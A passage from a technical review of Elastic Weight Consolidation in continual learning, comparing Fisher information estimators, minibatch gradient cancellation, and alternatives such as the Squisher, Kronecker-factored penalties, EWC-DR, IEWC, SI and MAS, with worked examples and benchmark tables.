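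The batched version probably exists because the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, return the gradient for a whole minibatch, not for each example. Getting individual gradients with these operations requires processing examples one at a time, which is slow, so some programmers square the minibatch gradient instead. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, do this, and van de Ven suspects it is the most common version in published work.

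### An example with one weight

Consider a model with a single weight $\theta$ that receives the input 1 and predicts label 1 with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the log-probability is $1 - p$ for label 1 and $-p$ for label 0. The exact Fisher information is therefore

$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p)$$

This is also the second derivative of the loss, whichever label is correct. If the true label is 1, the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$.

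| Probability of the true label | Exact | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

At $p = 0.9$, the sampled-label estimator draws label 1 with probability 0.9 and returns 0.01, or draws label 0 with probability 0.1 and returns 0.81. Its average is 0.09, the exact value.

The exact value is 9 times the empirical one at $p = 0.9$ and 99 times at $p = 0.99$. A larger $\lambda$ would correct this completely if the ratio were the same for every example, but it varies, so the two estimators can rank weights differently. The exact Fisher gives an example the same importance whether the model assigns probability 0.9 or 0.1 to the correct label, while the empirical Fisher gives it 81 times as much importance in the second case. This is the weakness noted earlier, that well-fitted examples barely count. Wiest and *Elastic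 Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) propose fixes.

### Why gradients cancel in a minibatch

Suppose the same model trains on ten examples, all with input 1, of which nine have label 1 and one has label 0. The loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, where the slope is $+0.1$ for each example with label 1 and $-0.9$ for the example with label 0. The empirical Fisher is $(9 \times 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09$, which equals the exact value because the labels occur exactly as often as the model predicts. The batched estimator adds the slopes before squaring. If all ten examples are in one minibatch, the sum is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, so the weight's estimated importance is zero.

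This happens for any model and any weight when the minibatch is the whole dataset, because training has reached a minimum precisely when the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Smaller minibatches cancel only in part. Let the slopes for one weight have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ across the examples. The empirical Fisher is $\mu^2 + s^2$. If a program averages the slopes over a random minibatch of $b$ examples and then squares the result, the expected value is

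$$\mu^2 + \frac{s^2}{b}$$

At the end of training $\mu$ is close to zero, so the batched value is about $b$ times too small. Making $\lambda$ about $b$ times larger compensates for this, an increase of two orders of magnitude for minibatches of 128. This agrees with van de Ven's finding on Split MNIST that the batched version needs a far larger $\lambda$ than the exact one.

The size and direction of the correction depend on whether the code averages or sums the loss over the minibatch. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) note in *Fishers for Free* that most implementations average it. Van de Ven's formula, reproduced in the table, sums the gradients, which would make the values about $b$ times too large and require a smaller $\lambda$, but his results fit the averaged version. Such details may explain some of the very large values of $\lambda$ in the literature. Chaudhry and colleagues, who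 estimate importance from minibatches during training, set $\lambda$ to 75,000 on Split MNIST and to 3 million on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

Changing $\lambda$ fully corrects the batched estimate only if $\mu$ is zero for every weight. If training stopped early, weights whose gradients still mostly point in one direction across examples have a large $\mu$, and the batched estimate exaggerates their importance relative to the others.

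Batching introduces no bias if the labels are sampled from the model. Each example's slope then has an expected value of zero, so the products of different examples' slopes average to zero, and the square of the sum has the same expected value as the sum of the squares. Li and colleagues cite a proof of this and conclude that the bias comes from using the true labels. A batched calculation with sampled labels would therefore be fast and unbiased, though noisier. Van de Ven did not include it among the five versions he tested.

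### The dispute over the empirical Fisher

Chaudhry and colleagues give two reasons for using the empirical Fisher in EWC. The true Fisher requires several gradient calculations per example, which they consider too much computation to be practical. They also argue that a well-trained network gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, so labels drawn from the network almost always match the true labels, and the two matrices should behave very similarly.

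Kunstner and colleagues reject both reasons. Sampling one label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical version. They also show that the two matrices converge at a minimum only under strong conditions. The model must be able to represent the process that produced the labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the size of the model, to find the right weights. Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, in which case the individual gradients and the empirical Fisher approach zero. Chaudhry and colleagues also observe that the empirical Fisher goes to zero at an optimum, which fits poorly with their own recommendation.

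The one-weight example shows how both sides can seem right. As $p$ approaches 1, the exact and empirical values both approach zero, so the difference between them shrinks, but the ratio of exact to empirical, $p/(1-p)$, grows without limit. Kunstner and colleagues have the better argument here because EWC multiplies importance values by a $\lambda$ that the user tunes, which makes the ratios between those values matter much more than their overall size.

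Their experiments are less directly relevant to EWC. In one, they fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 artificial data points. When the data met the model's assumptions, the empirical Fisher was close to the true one at the minimum. When the two classes had differently shaped distributions, which the model does not allow for, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong. Yet the model classified at least 85% of points correctly in that case, compared with 73% in the first. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the empirical Fisher is a good approximation.

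Other tests used each matrix to rescale the steps of gradient descent. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset, but in a regression on Boston house prices it sometimes produced steps in almost the opposite direction to the true Fisher's. EWC avoids the worst of these failures because it calculates the matrix at the end of training and multiplies by it, rather than using it far from the minimum and dividing by it as these tests did.

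*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already argued that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the true one as a measure of curvature. Wiest agrees that the estimators are not interchangeable, but his derivation, described earlier, justifies the empirical version without relying on curvature. The usefulness of that version then depends on whether keeping the loss on each old example fixed prevents forgetting, which has to be tested experimentally.

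### Comparing the estimators in practice

Van de Ven tested all five estimators on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides small colour photographs into five tasks of two classes each. Both tests were task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task. Split MNIST used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, and Split CIFAR-10 used a reduced ResNet-18, a standard network for images, trained from scratch. Each task had 2,000 training steps. Van de Ven tried a wide range of $\lambda$ for each estimator and ran every experiment 30 times with different random seeds.

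The table gives the final accuracy averaged over the five tasks, for the best $\lambda$, with its standard error. It also gives the total training time.

| Estimator | Split MNIST accuracy (%) | Time (s) | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 121 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 58 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 101 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
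| Empirical | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 100 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Batched (128 examples) | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 58 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 53 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

On Split MNIST the estimators performed equally well once each had its own $\lambda$. On Split CIFAR-10 the exact calculation scored 1.6 points higher than the empirical one, and van de Ven describes the exact versions as substantially better. That may be a little strong, given standard errors of about 0.7 on each figure, but both exact versions did score higher than all three alternatives, which supports him. Training with no penalty scored about 14 points below the worst of the five. The batched version did as well as the empirical one, which suggests that in this test cancellation mainly changed the scale of the importance values and not their order.

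The subset result is the most useful in practice. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation with 500 examples per task added 41 seconds to training, compared with 345 seconds for the full dataset, and its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. The batched version took the same time as the subset and scored 1.2 points less. But these tasks have only two classes, so the exact method needed two gradients per example. With 1,000 classes it would need 1,000, which would make sampled labels more attractive.

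Based on these results, Van de Ven recommends that researchers describe how they calculate the Fisher information and not reuse the best $\lambda$ from another paper unless the implementations match. He also recommends calculating the Fisher exactly where possible and, if computation is limited, using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. He thinks many published EWC results would improve with a better calculation, which matters because so many studies use EWC as a baseline.

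### Reusing the optimiser's record of squared gradients

Li and colleagues avoid the extra calculation altogether. Most neural networks train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. To do this, Adam keeps a running average $v_i$ of each weight's squared minibatch gradient:

$$v_i \leftarrow \alpha\, v_i + (1 - \alpha)\left(\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n \in B} g_n(y_n)\right)^2$$

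At the end of training, the optimizer's running averages of squared gradients are already in memory. Li and colleagues use them in place of the Fisher information and call the result the Squisher, for "squared gradient accumulator". Each gradient is averaged over a batch before it is squared, so gradients of opposite sign cancel, as they do in the batched estimator. The Squisher also includes gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different. With the usual setting, $\alpha = 0.999$, a past gradient's influence falls by about two-thirds every 1,000 steps.

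The Squisher was compared with the empirical Fisher in EWC on three task-incremental benchmarks. These include Permuted MNIST, the shuffled-pixel test described earlier, and Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks of ten classes each. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Benchmark | Fisher (%) | Squisher (%) | No penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 78.17 |
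| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

Li and colleagues write that the Squisher performs slightly better than the Fisher in these tests, but in their own figures it does slightly worse on all three. The differences are small compared with the benefit of having a penalty at all.

The Squisher works only with a suitable $\lambda$. When they kept the value tuned for the Fisher, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 61.53%, no better than training without a penalty. They suggest multiplying the Fisher's $\lambda$ by $N$, the number of examples in the original Fisher calculation, and then searching around that value. They have no formal justification for this rule, and the cancellation argument alone would suggest multiplying by the minibatch size. A shorter memory in the running average also reduced accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, to 72.80% with $\alpha = 0.95$.

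The results were more mixed in the harder settings. On class-incremental Permuted MNIST, the Squisher reached 29.64%, against 48.25% for the Fisher and 46.73% with no penalty. On domain-incremental Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, it beat the Fisher by 4.1 and 1.4 points. Li and colleagues left these settings out of their main comparison because EWC performs poorly in them anyway, but the Permuted MNIST result shows that the two measures are not always interchangeable.

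Calculating the Fisher took 332 seconds on Split MNIST, 1,246 on Split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours on Permuted MNIST, while preparing the Squisher took less than a second. Van de Ven's subset method saves much of that time without changing the formula, so speed alone is a modest reason to switch to the Squisher. The Squisher has a clearer advantage when task A's data is no longer available, since it needs only the optimiser's stored values. But those values must also have been kept, and developers rarely release them with a trained model.

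## When Fisher information misjudges which weights matter

EWC can only protect the right weights if its importance values are accurate, and researchers have found three faults in them. The values can be close to zero for weights that matter, they leave out interactions between weights, and examples the network already classifies confidently hardly affect them.

### Noise on weights that should not matter

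Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the importance values because their Atari agent, which learned ten games with one network, scored less than ten separate networks would have. They trained an agent on a single game, Breakout, then added random noise to its weights and recorded how the score changed as the noise grew. Each score came from ten full games, with fresh noise at every time step. They compared three kinds of noise:

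- equal noise on every weight;
- noise shaped by the inverse of the Fisher information, which is largest on the least important weights and so imitates the changes that EWC permits;
- noise only in directions where the Fisher information is zero, which should not affect the network's output at all.

Adding equal noise to all the weights did the most harm, so the diagonal Fisher contains information about which weights matter. But noise in directions where the Fisher was zero did as much harm as noise shaped by the inverse Fisher. The pattern was the same for every game the agent had learned.

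The similar effects of these two kinds of noise are not very surprising, since inverse-Fisher noise falls mostly on low-importance weights. It matters more that noise in the zero-Fisher directions did any harm, probably because the Fisher information describes the network only at the anchor. For example, a rectified linear unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a unit is off for every old input, its incoming weights have zero gradient and therefore zero importance, but a large enough change to them can turn the unit on.

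Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC is overconfident that certain weights are unimportant, and they described this as underestimating the weights' uncertainty. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, concluded that the Laplace approximation overestimates uncertainty. Both descriptions mean that the penalty is too weak, but Ritter and colleagues' wording fits the mathematics better because a low importance value corresponds to a wide Gaussian. As evidence, they reported that a multiplier of 3 on the importance values worked better than the theoretical value of 1. Huszár had expected the Laplace approximation to err in the other direction.

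Increasing $\lambda$ does not correct the fault where $F_i$ is zero, because the penalty on that weight remains zero. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight and so account for a region around the anchor. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, describes one such method, Variational Continual Learning, whose inventors say that it uses a smoothed version of the Fisher.

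### Interactions between weights

Suppose task A's loss depends only on the sum of two weights, $L_A = \frac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$, and the anchor is $(0, 0)$. The curvature along each weight is 1, so the diagonal penalty with $\lambda = 1$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$. Moving the weights to $(1, -1)$ leaves the loss at 0 because the changes cancel, while moving them to $(1, 1)$ raises it to 2. The penalty is 1 in both cases, which is too high for the first move and too low for the second.

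Storing the full matrix would solve this, but it is far too large for most networks. Ritter and colleagues keep the interactions within each layer and drop those between layers. A layer with input vector $a$ and weight matrix $W$ computes $h = Wa$. For a single example, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's weights have the form

$$H_{\text{layer}} = (a a^\top) \otimes \mathcal{H}$$

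Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to $h$, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies a full copy of one matrix by each entry of the other. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so $H_{\text{layer}}$ has 100 million entries, but the two factors have only 20,000 between them. For a whole dataset, the method averages each factor separately, which assumes that they are independent. If $\Delta$ is the change in $W$ since the old task, and $Q$ and $\mathcal{H}$ now stand for the averaged factors, the penalty for the layer is

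$$\frac{1}{2}\,\text{tr}\left(\Delta^\top \mathcal{H}\, \Delta\, Q\right)$$

A program can calculate this without ever forming the large matrix. Like EWC, the method uses the Fisher information in place of the Hessian.

In their hardest test, a network with only two hidden layers of 100 units learned 50 versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. The Kronecker-factored penalty kept average accuracy above 90%, almost as high as with joint training on all the data. At $\lambda = 3$, the network did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. No value of $\lambda$ achieved this balance with the diagonal penalty.

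They also trained a convolutional network on five image datasets in turn, with a separate output layer for each. The table gives the final accuracy, in percent, of the version that keeps one penalty per task, as EWC does.

| Dataset, in training order | Diagonal (EWC) | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.83 | 97.85 |
| notMNIST (printed letters) | 94.73 | 94.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.13 | 89.31 |
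| SVHN (street numbers) | 79.80 | 85.75 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 53.29 | 58.78 |
| Average | 82.96 | 85.32 |

Almost all of the gain came from the last two datasets. The diagonal penalty preserved performance on the first three just as well but made the network less able to learn the last two, as expected of a penalty that also discourages harmless changes.

When Ritter and colleagues split MNIST into two tasks of five digits each, the Kronecker-factored version was only slightly better. The improvement seems to matter most when the sequence of tasks is long or later tasks are harder. Benzing's review mentions two other fixes: rotating the network's weights so that the latest Fisher matrix becomes diagonal, and using the full Hessian in small networks. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies Laplace penalties to fine-tuning that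 trains only a small part of a large model.

### A single direction for diffusion models

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, replaced the diagonal with one direction in weight space. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, and it learns to do this by predicting the noise in images that have had noise added. When an image is almost all noise, the best prediction is close to a scaled copy of the input. In this situation, Wang and colleagues argue, the gradients of different examples lie along nearly the same line and differ mainly in length. If $\mu$ is the average gradient, the whole Fisher matrix is then close to $c\,\mu\mu^\top$, and the penalty is

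$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\left(\mu^\top(\theta - \theta_A^*)\right)^2, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu^\top g)^2\right]}{\lVert\mu\rVert^4}$$

This requires storing the constant $c$ and, as with the diagonal, one number per weight in addition to the anchor. Weights can move freely as long as their combined movement along $\mu$ is zero.

The proof has a gap because it replaces the matrix $xx^\top$, where $x$ is a single noisy input, with $\lVert x\rVert^2$ times the identity matrix. These are not equal when $x$ has more than one component, so the case for the approximation depends on measurements. In a diffusion model small enough to compute the full Fisher matrix, the largest eigenvalue was usually one or two orders of magnitude above the next. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative error of nearly 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the matrix with zeros. The largest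 eigenvalue accounted for roughly 99% of the total in the diffusion model at high noise, but only about 50% in a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator.

The method also depends on training stopping slightly short of a minimum, because at an exact minimum the average gradient $\mu$ is zero and there is no direction to protect. The original derivation of EWC, by contrast, assumes that $\mu$ is zero.

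Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on models that learned to generate new classes of images in stages. They ran each method with and without generative distillation, a form of replay in which the old model generates images and the new model learns to imitate the old model's predictions on them. The table gives the average Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, and forgetting, the rise in FID after later tasks. Lower values are better for both.

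| Method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 forgetting | ImageNet FID | ImageNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 115.4 | 72.5 | 265.9 | 67.9 |
| Diagonal | 128.6 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |

With distillation, the rank-1 penalty was clearly better than the diagonal one. Without distillation, it did not reduce forgetting more than the diagonal penalty, and on CIFAR-10 neither was better than no penalty. Wang and colleagues explain that separate tasks can lead to solutions that are far apart, in which case a more accurate penalty doesn't help. They used a penalty strength of 15,000 throughout. Different importance measures usually need different strengths, so this may have put the diagonal penalty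 at a disadvantage.

### Why confident examples hardly count

In a classifier's last layer, the raw score for class $k$, also called its logit, is $z_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$, where the $h_j$ are features from the layer before. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_k$ is the residual $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A single example therefore contributes the following to the empirical Fisher of a last-layer weight:

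$$(p_k - y_k)^2\,h_j^2$$

When the network gives nearly all the probability to the correct class, the difference $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero for every class. The gradients in earlier layers depend on the same differences, so the importance values there shrink too.

As with the choice of estimator, a larger $\lambda$ corrects the overall scale but not the differences between examples. Wiest found that, in a classification test and a regression test, the 95th percentile of individual examples' contributions was more than 1,000 times the 5th.

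The examples that contribute most to the Fisher information may not be worth remembering. Wiest trained a small network on 512 points after mislabelling 5% of them. The mislabelled points accounted for 78% of the total importance (the trace of the empirical Fisher matrix), because the network fitted them worst.

### Logit reversal

*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* proposes a one-line change known as EWC-DR. While calculating importance, and only then, the program multiplies every logit by $-1$. The probabilities become

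$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}$$

and the importance factor becomes $(y_k - \tilde{p}_k)^2$. When the original network is confident and correct, $\tilde{p}_k$ is close to 0 for the correct class, so its factor is close to 1.

The one-weight logistic model from the discussion of Fisher estimators shows the effect. The true label is 1, and the model gives it probability $p$. The last column of the table shows Wiest's alternative fix, which divides each example's contribution by the squared slope of its loss with respect to the output.

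| $p$ | Exact Fisher, $p(1-p)$ | Empirical, $(1-p)^2$ | Reversed, $p^2$ | Normalised, undamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 1 |

The paper presents logit reversal as a better way to compute the Fisher information matrix, but the result no longer estimates Fisher information. As $p$ approaches 1, the exact value falls to 0 while the reversed value rises to 1. More data does not remove the difference. In the earlier case of ten examples, nine with label 1 and one with label 0, the exact and empirical values agree at 0.09, but the reversed version gives $(9 \times 0.81 + 0.01)/10 = 0.73$. The arguments that justify EWC through the curvature of the loss, or through changes in predicted probabilities, therefore don't apply to EWC-DR.

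What it does measure follows from the gradient of the reversed loss:

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \theta_i} - \sum_k \tilde{p}_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $c$ is the correct class. This is the weight's effect on the gap between the correct class's logit and a weighted average of all the logits, in which the lowest count most. It is a reasonable heuristic, since lowering the correct logit can cause forgetting. But the network's answer changes when the runner-up overtakes the correct class, and logit reversal gives the runner-up very little weight.

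Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 5, 0 and $-5$, and the class with 5 is correct. The factors for the last-layer weights are then:

| Method | Correct class (5) | Runner-up (0) | Lowest class (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |
| Logit reversal | 1.00 | 0.000045 | 0.99 |
| Normalised, undamped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

Logit reversal protects the weights of the least likely class almost as strongly as those of the correct one. The paper criticises Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), an older method that scores each weight by how sensitive the outputs are to it, for the same fault, which it calls redundant protection. The problem should be milder with many classes, because the low logits usually share the probability $\tilde{p}$. In the paper's CIFAR-100 measurements for images of one class, EWC-DR gave the correct class 62% of the last-layer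 importance across the five classes reported, compared with 56% for ordinary EWC and 33% for MAS. But EWC's total importance was more than 150 times smaller than EWC-DR's.

### EWC-DR in class-incremental tests

The main experiments trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on growing sets of classes without storing old images. In the big-start setting, it learned half of the classes first and the rest in equal steps. In the equal-split setting, all tasks were the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent after the last task for the ten-step versions.

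| Dataset and setting | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, big start | 11.53 | 29.09 | 44.88 |
| CIFAR-100, equal split | 10.62 | 23.41 | 29.41 |
| ImageNet-Subset, big start | 5.76 | 13.72 | 58.94 |
| ImageNet-Subset, equal split | 10.60 | 24.36 | 35.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, big start | 7.00 | 15.32 | 31.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, equal split | 11.42 | 11.56 | 21.46 |

EWC-DR was also better than EWC in all five-step and twenty-step versions. In a separate test, a pre-trained model learned four tasks that combine images and text. Average accuracy after the last task was 52.59% with EWC-DR and 42.99% with EWC, and the model learned each new task equally well with either method.

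These gains are large, but the tests don't show how much of them came from ranking the weights better. The paper reports a search over $\lambda$ for EWC-DR, which worked best at around 10,000 to 20,000, but it reports no such search for EWC. Because the reversed gradients are much larger, the same $\lambda$ gives EWC-DR a much stronger penalty.

Cancellation may also have contributed. The paper's pseudocode squares the gradient of a whole minibatch, and its experiments used PyCIL, whose EWC does the same. In the ten-example case, the ordinary slopes cancel completely, but the reversed slopes average $-0.8$, which gives an importance of 0.64. The reversed slopes don't cancel because the network is not at a minimum of the reversed loss. An EWC baseline that squares each example's gradient separately would show how much cancellation contributed.

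Wiest's comparison, with each method tuned separately, gave more mixed results. EWC-DR scored 3 points below EWC on one image benchmark, tied with it on a language benchmark and scored far higher in image segmentation.

### Normalising each example's contribution

Wiest's own fix, improved EWC (IEWC), also gives well-fitted examples more influence, but it keeps the direction of the original gradient. In his derivation, described earlier, ordinary EWC penalises the change in each old example's loss, whereas IEWC penalises how far the network's output moves from the set of outputs with the same loss as the original output.

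Let $r$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs for one old example. If the outputs move by $\Delta z$, the loss changes by about $r^\top \Delta z$. The distance from the outputs with unchanged loss is this change divided by the steepness of the loss:

$$\frac{|r^\top \Delta z|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Squaring the distance and expressing $\Delta z$ in terms of the weights gives the importance matrix

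$$M = \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_n \frac{g_n g_n^\top}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2 + \tau}$$

Without the division, this would be the empirical Fisher. In the logistic model, $g$ and $r$ are the same number, so the undamped ratio is 1 for any $p$. In the three-class example, the normalised version protects the correct class and the runner-up equally, because their logits affect the loss most. Like logit reversal, normalisation no longer gives an estimate of Fisher information, but its derivation doesn't require one.

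The damping constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero when an example fits perfectly. Wiest sets it to 1% of the median of the non-zero $\lVert r_n \rVert^2$. Damping brings back some of the original fault, because examples that the network fits very closely count for less. In the ten-example case the median is 0.01, so $\tau$ is 0.0001 and an example with $p = 0.9$ counts for 0.99. With the same $\tau$, an example with $p = 0.999$ would count for only 0.01.

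### IEWC's results

Wiest first compared the methods on five kinds of problem, choosing each method's settings by the same scores he then reported. These scores therefore show what each method can reach under favourable tuning. The weighted version of IEWC gives more influence to examples whose gradients point in new directions.

| Benchmark | No penalty | EWC | EWC-DR | IEWC | Weighted IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
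| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 28.96 | 59.81 | 56.87 | 63.32 | 62.50 |
| TRACE, language tasks, score (%) | 57.60 | 59.72 | 59.72 | 59.38 | 62.72 |
| VOC 15–5, segmentation, overlap (%) | 9.17 | 9.46 | 30.80 | 46.78 | 42.74 |
| Forecasting, squared error | 0.2733 | 0.2388 | – | 0.2418 | 0.2383 |
| Image generation, squared error | 0.0676 | 0.0296 | – | 0.0298 | 0.0293 |

The most striking result is in segmentation, where the network learned to label every pixel of a photograph with one of 15 object classes and then learned five more. EWC did almost nothing to prevent forgetting, while IEWC raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 9% to 47%. But this result comes only from the favourably tuned study. In forecasting and image generation, the unweighted version was slightly worse than EWC.

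Wiest then ran a stricter test on ImageNet-R and TRACE. He chose $\lambda$ from five fixed values using separate validation data and used the test data only once. For ImageNet-R, a pre-trained vision network learned 200 classes in ten tasks, with ten class orders. EWC reached 64.16% accuracy and IEWC 66.16%, a gain of 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). EWC with labels sampled from the model, which estimates the true Fisher, reached 64.77%. For all three methods, the largest $\lambda$ did best on the validation data, so the best settings may lie above the range tested. Joint training on all the data reached 81.99%.

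On TRACE the two methods tied, with IEWC 0.11 points lower (confidence interval $-1.48$ to 1.27). This tie is weak evidence about the importance measures, because EWC scored only 0.06 points above training with no penalty. The weighted version's lead on TRACE also disappeared in the stricter test, although one of the three language tasks was different.

IEWC's clearest advantage may be with mislabelled data. On CIFAR-100 with a quarter of the training labels wrong, EWC's accuracy fell from 56.17% to 27.73%, EWC-DR's from 59.32% to 45.98%, and IEWC's from 59.78% to 53.22%. These figures again come from the best settings for each method, but they are consistent with the small experiment in which mislabelled points dominated the importance values.

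### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

Two older methods keep EWC's quadratic penalty but measure each weight's importance without explicitly computing the Fisher information. Both are still common baselines, for example in *SPARS* (2026), a paper on a newer continual learning method.

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure how much each weight helped to reduce the loss during training. At every step, Synaptic Intelligence (SI) multiplies the gradient for a weight by the change in that weight and adds the result, with its sign reversed, to a running total $\omega_i$. The totals for all the weights add up to approximately the fall in the loss. At the end of the task, SI divides by the squared distance that the weight moved:

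$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\Delta\theta_i)^2 + \xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. If a single weight with loss $5\theta^2$ moves from 1 to 0, the loss falls by 5 over a distance of 1, so $\Omega = 5$ and the penalty $\Omega\theta^2$ equals the loss. SI needs no second pass over the data and uses the whole course of training, which seems to answer the criticism that EWC measures importance at only one point.

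*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) measures a weight's importance by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes. It takes the absolute slope of the output's squared length with respect to the weight and averages it over inputs. This requires no labels, so importance can be computed from the data the network processes in use, and the penalty can more strongly protect knowledge that the network uses often.

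Benzing argues that both methods work because they approximate the square root of the Fisher information. SI does this because of a bias in how programs calculate it. Suppose the true gradient is $g$ and a minibatch gives $g + \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is random noise. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the size of the step is also $g + \sigma$. SI should add $g(g + \sigma)$, but it uses the same minibatch for both factors and adds $(g + \sigma)^2$. The extra part averages to the variance of the noise. The batched Fisher estimator also computes the expected value of $(g + \sigma)^2$.

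The Adam optimiser also divides each step by $\sqrt{v_i}$, the square root of its running average of squared gradients. The total is then roughly proportional to $v_i/\sqrt{v_i} = \sqrt{v_i}$, and the Squisher uses $v_i$ in place of the Fisher information. Benzing found that the biased part was five to six times larger than the part SI was meant to capture.

For MAS, the argument is that a confident network's output depends almost entirely on its most likely label, so MAS is close to the average absolute gradient, while the Fisher is the average squared gradient. If the gradients are normally distributed with a mean near zero, MAS is about $0.8$ times the square root of the Fisher. Correlations between MAS and the square root of the Fisher were around 0.9 on Permuted MNIST and almost 1 on CIFAR.

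Benzing tested the explanation by removing the supposed bias from SI and by using the bias alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent on ten Permuted MNIST tasks and six CIFAR tasks.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI without the bias | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Only the bias of SI | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
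| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Removing the bias made SI perform worse, while using only the bias matched or slightly improved SI's performance. This is strong evidence against the original explanation of why SI works. Benzing also predicted that SI would suffer with large minibatches, which contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per minibatch, SI's CIFAR accuracy fell to 70.0%, while a version that uses $\sqrt{v_i}$ directly, with a correction for large minibatches, reached 74.4%.

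Taking the square root makes importance values less uneven. If one weight's Fisher value is 100 times another's, its square root is only 10 times the other's. Benzing knows of no clear theoretical reason to prefer the square root, and the accuracies in the table differ little.

Other comparisons disagree about how the methods rank. In Ritter and colleagues' five-dataset test, SI averaged 77.21% and EWC 82.96%. In the EWC-DR paper, MAS was 18 points ahead of EWC on CIFAR-100 with a big start and ten steps, but in Wiest's stricter test it was 18 points behind on ImageNet-R. The tasks, networks and calculations all differed. Benzing notes that the MAS paper suggests using predicted probabilities while its code appears to use raw logits, and EWC baselines vary in the estimator they use. Results labeled only "MAS" and "EWC" are therefore weak evidence about which principle is better.

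## Protecting more than one earlier task

The derivation of EWC covers one old task and one new task, but most applications involve longer sequences. Kirkpatrick and colleagues dealt with a third task, C, in two sentences. Training should keep the weights close to the values learned for A and for B, either with two penalties or with one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is also quadratic. In their Atari experiments they added a penalty for each game the agent had played for at least 20 million frames, with the anchor at the network's current weights. For task C, one penalty per old task gives

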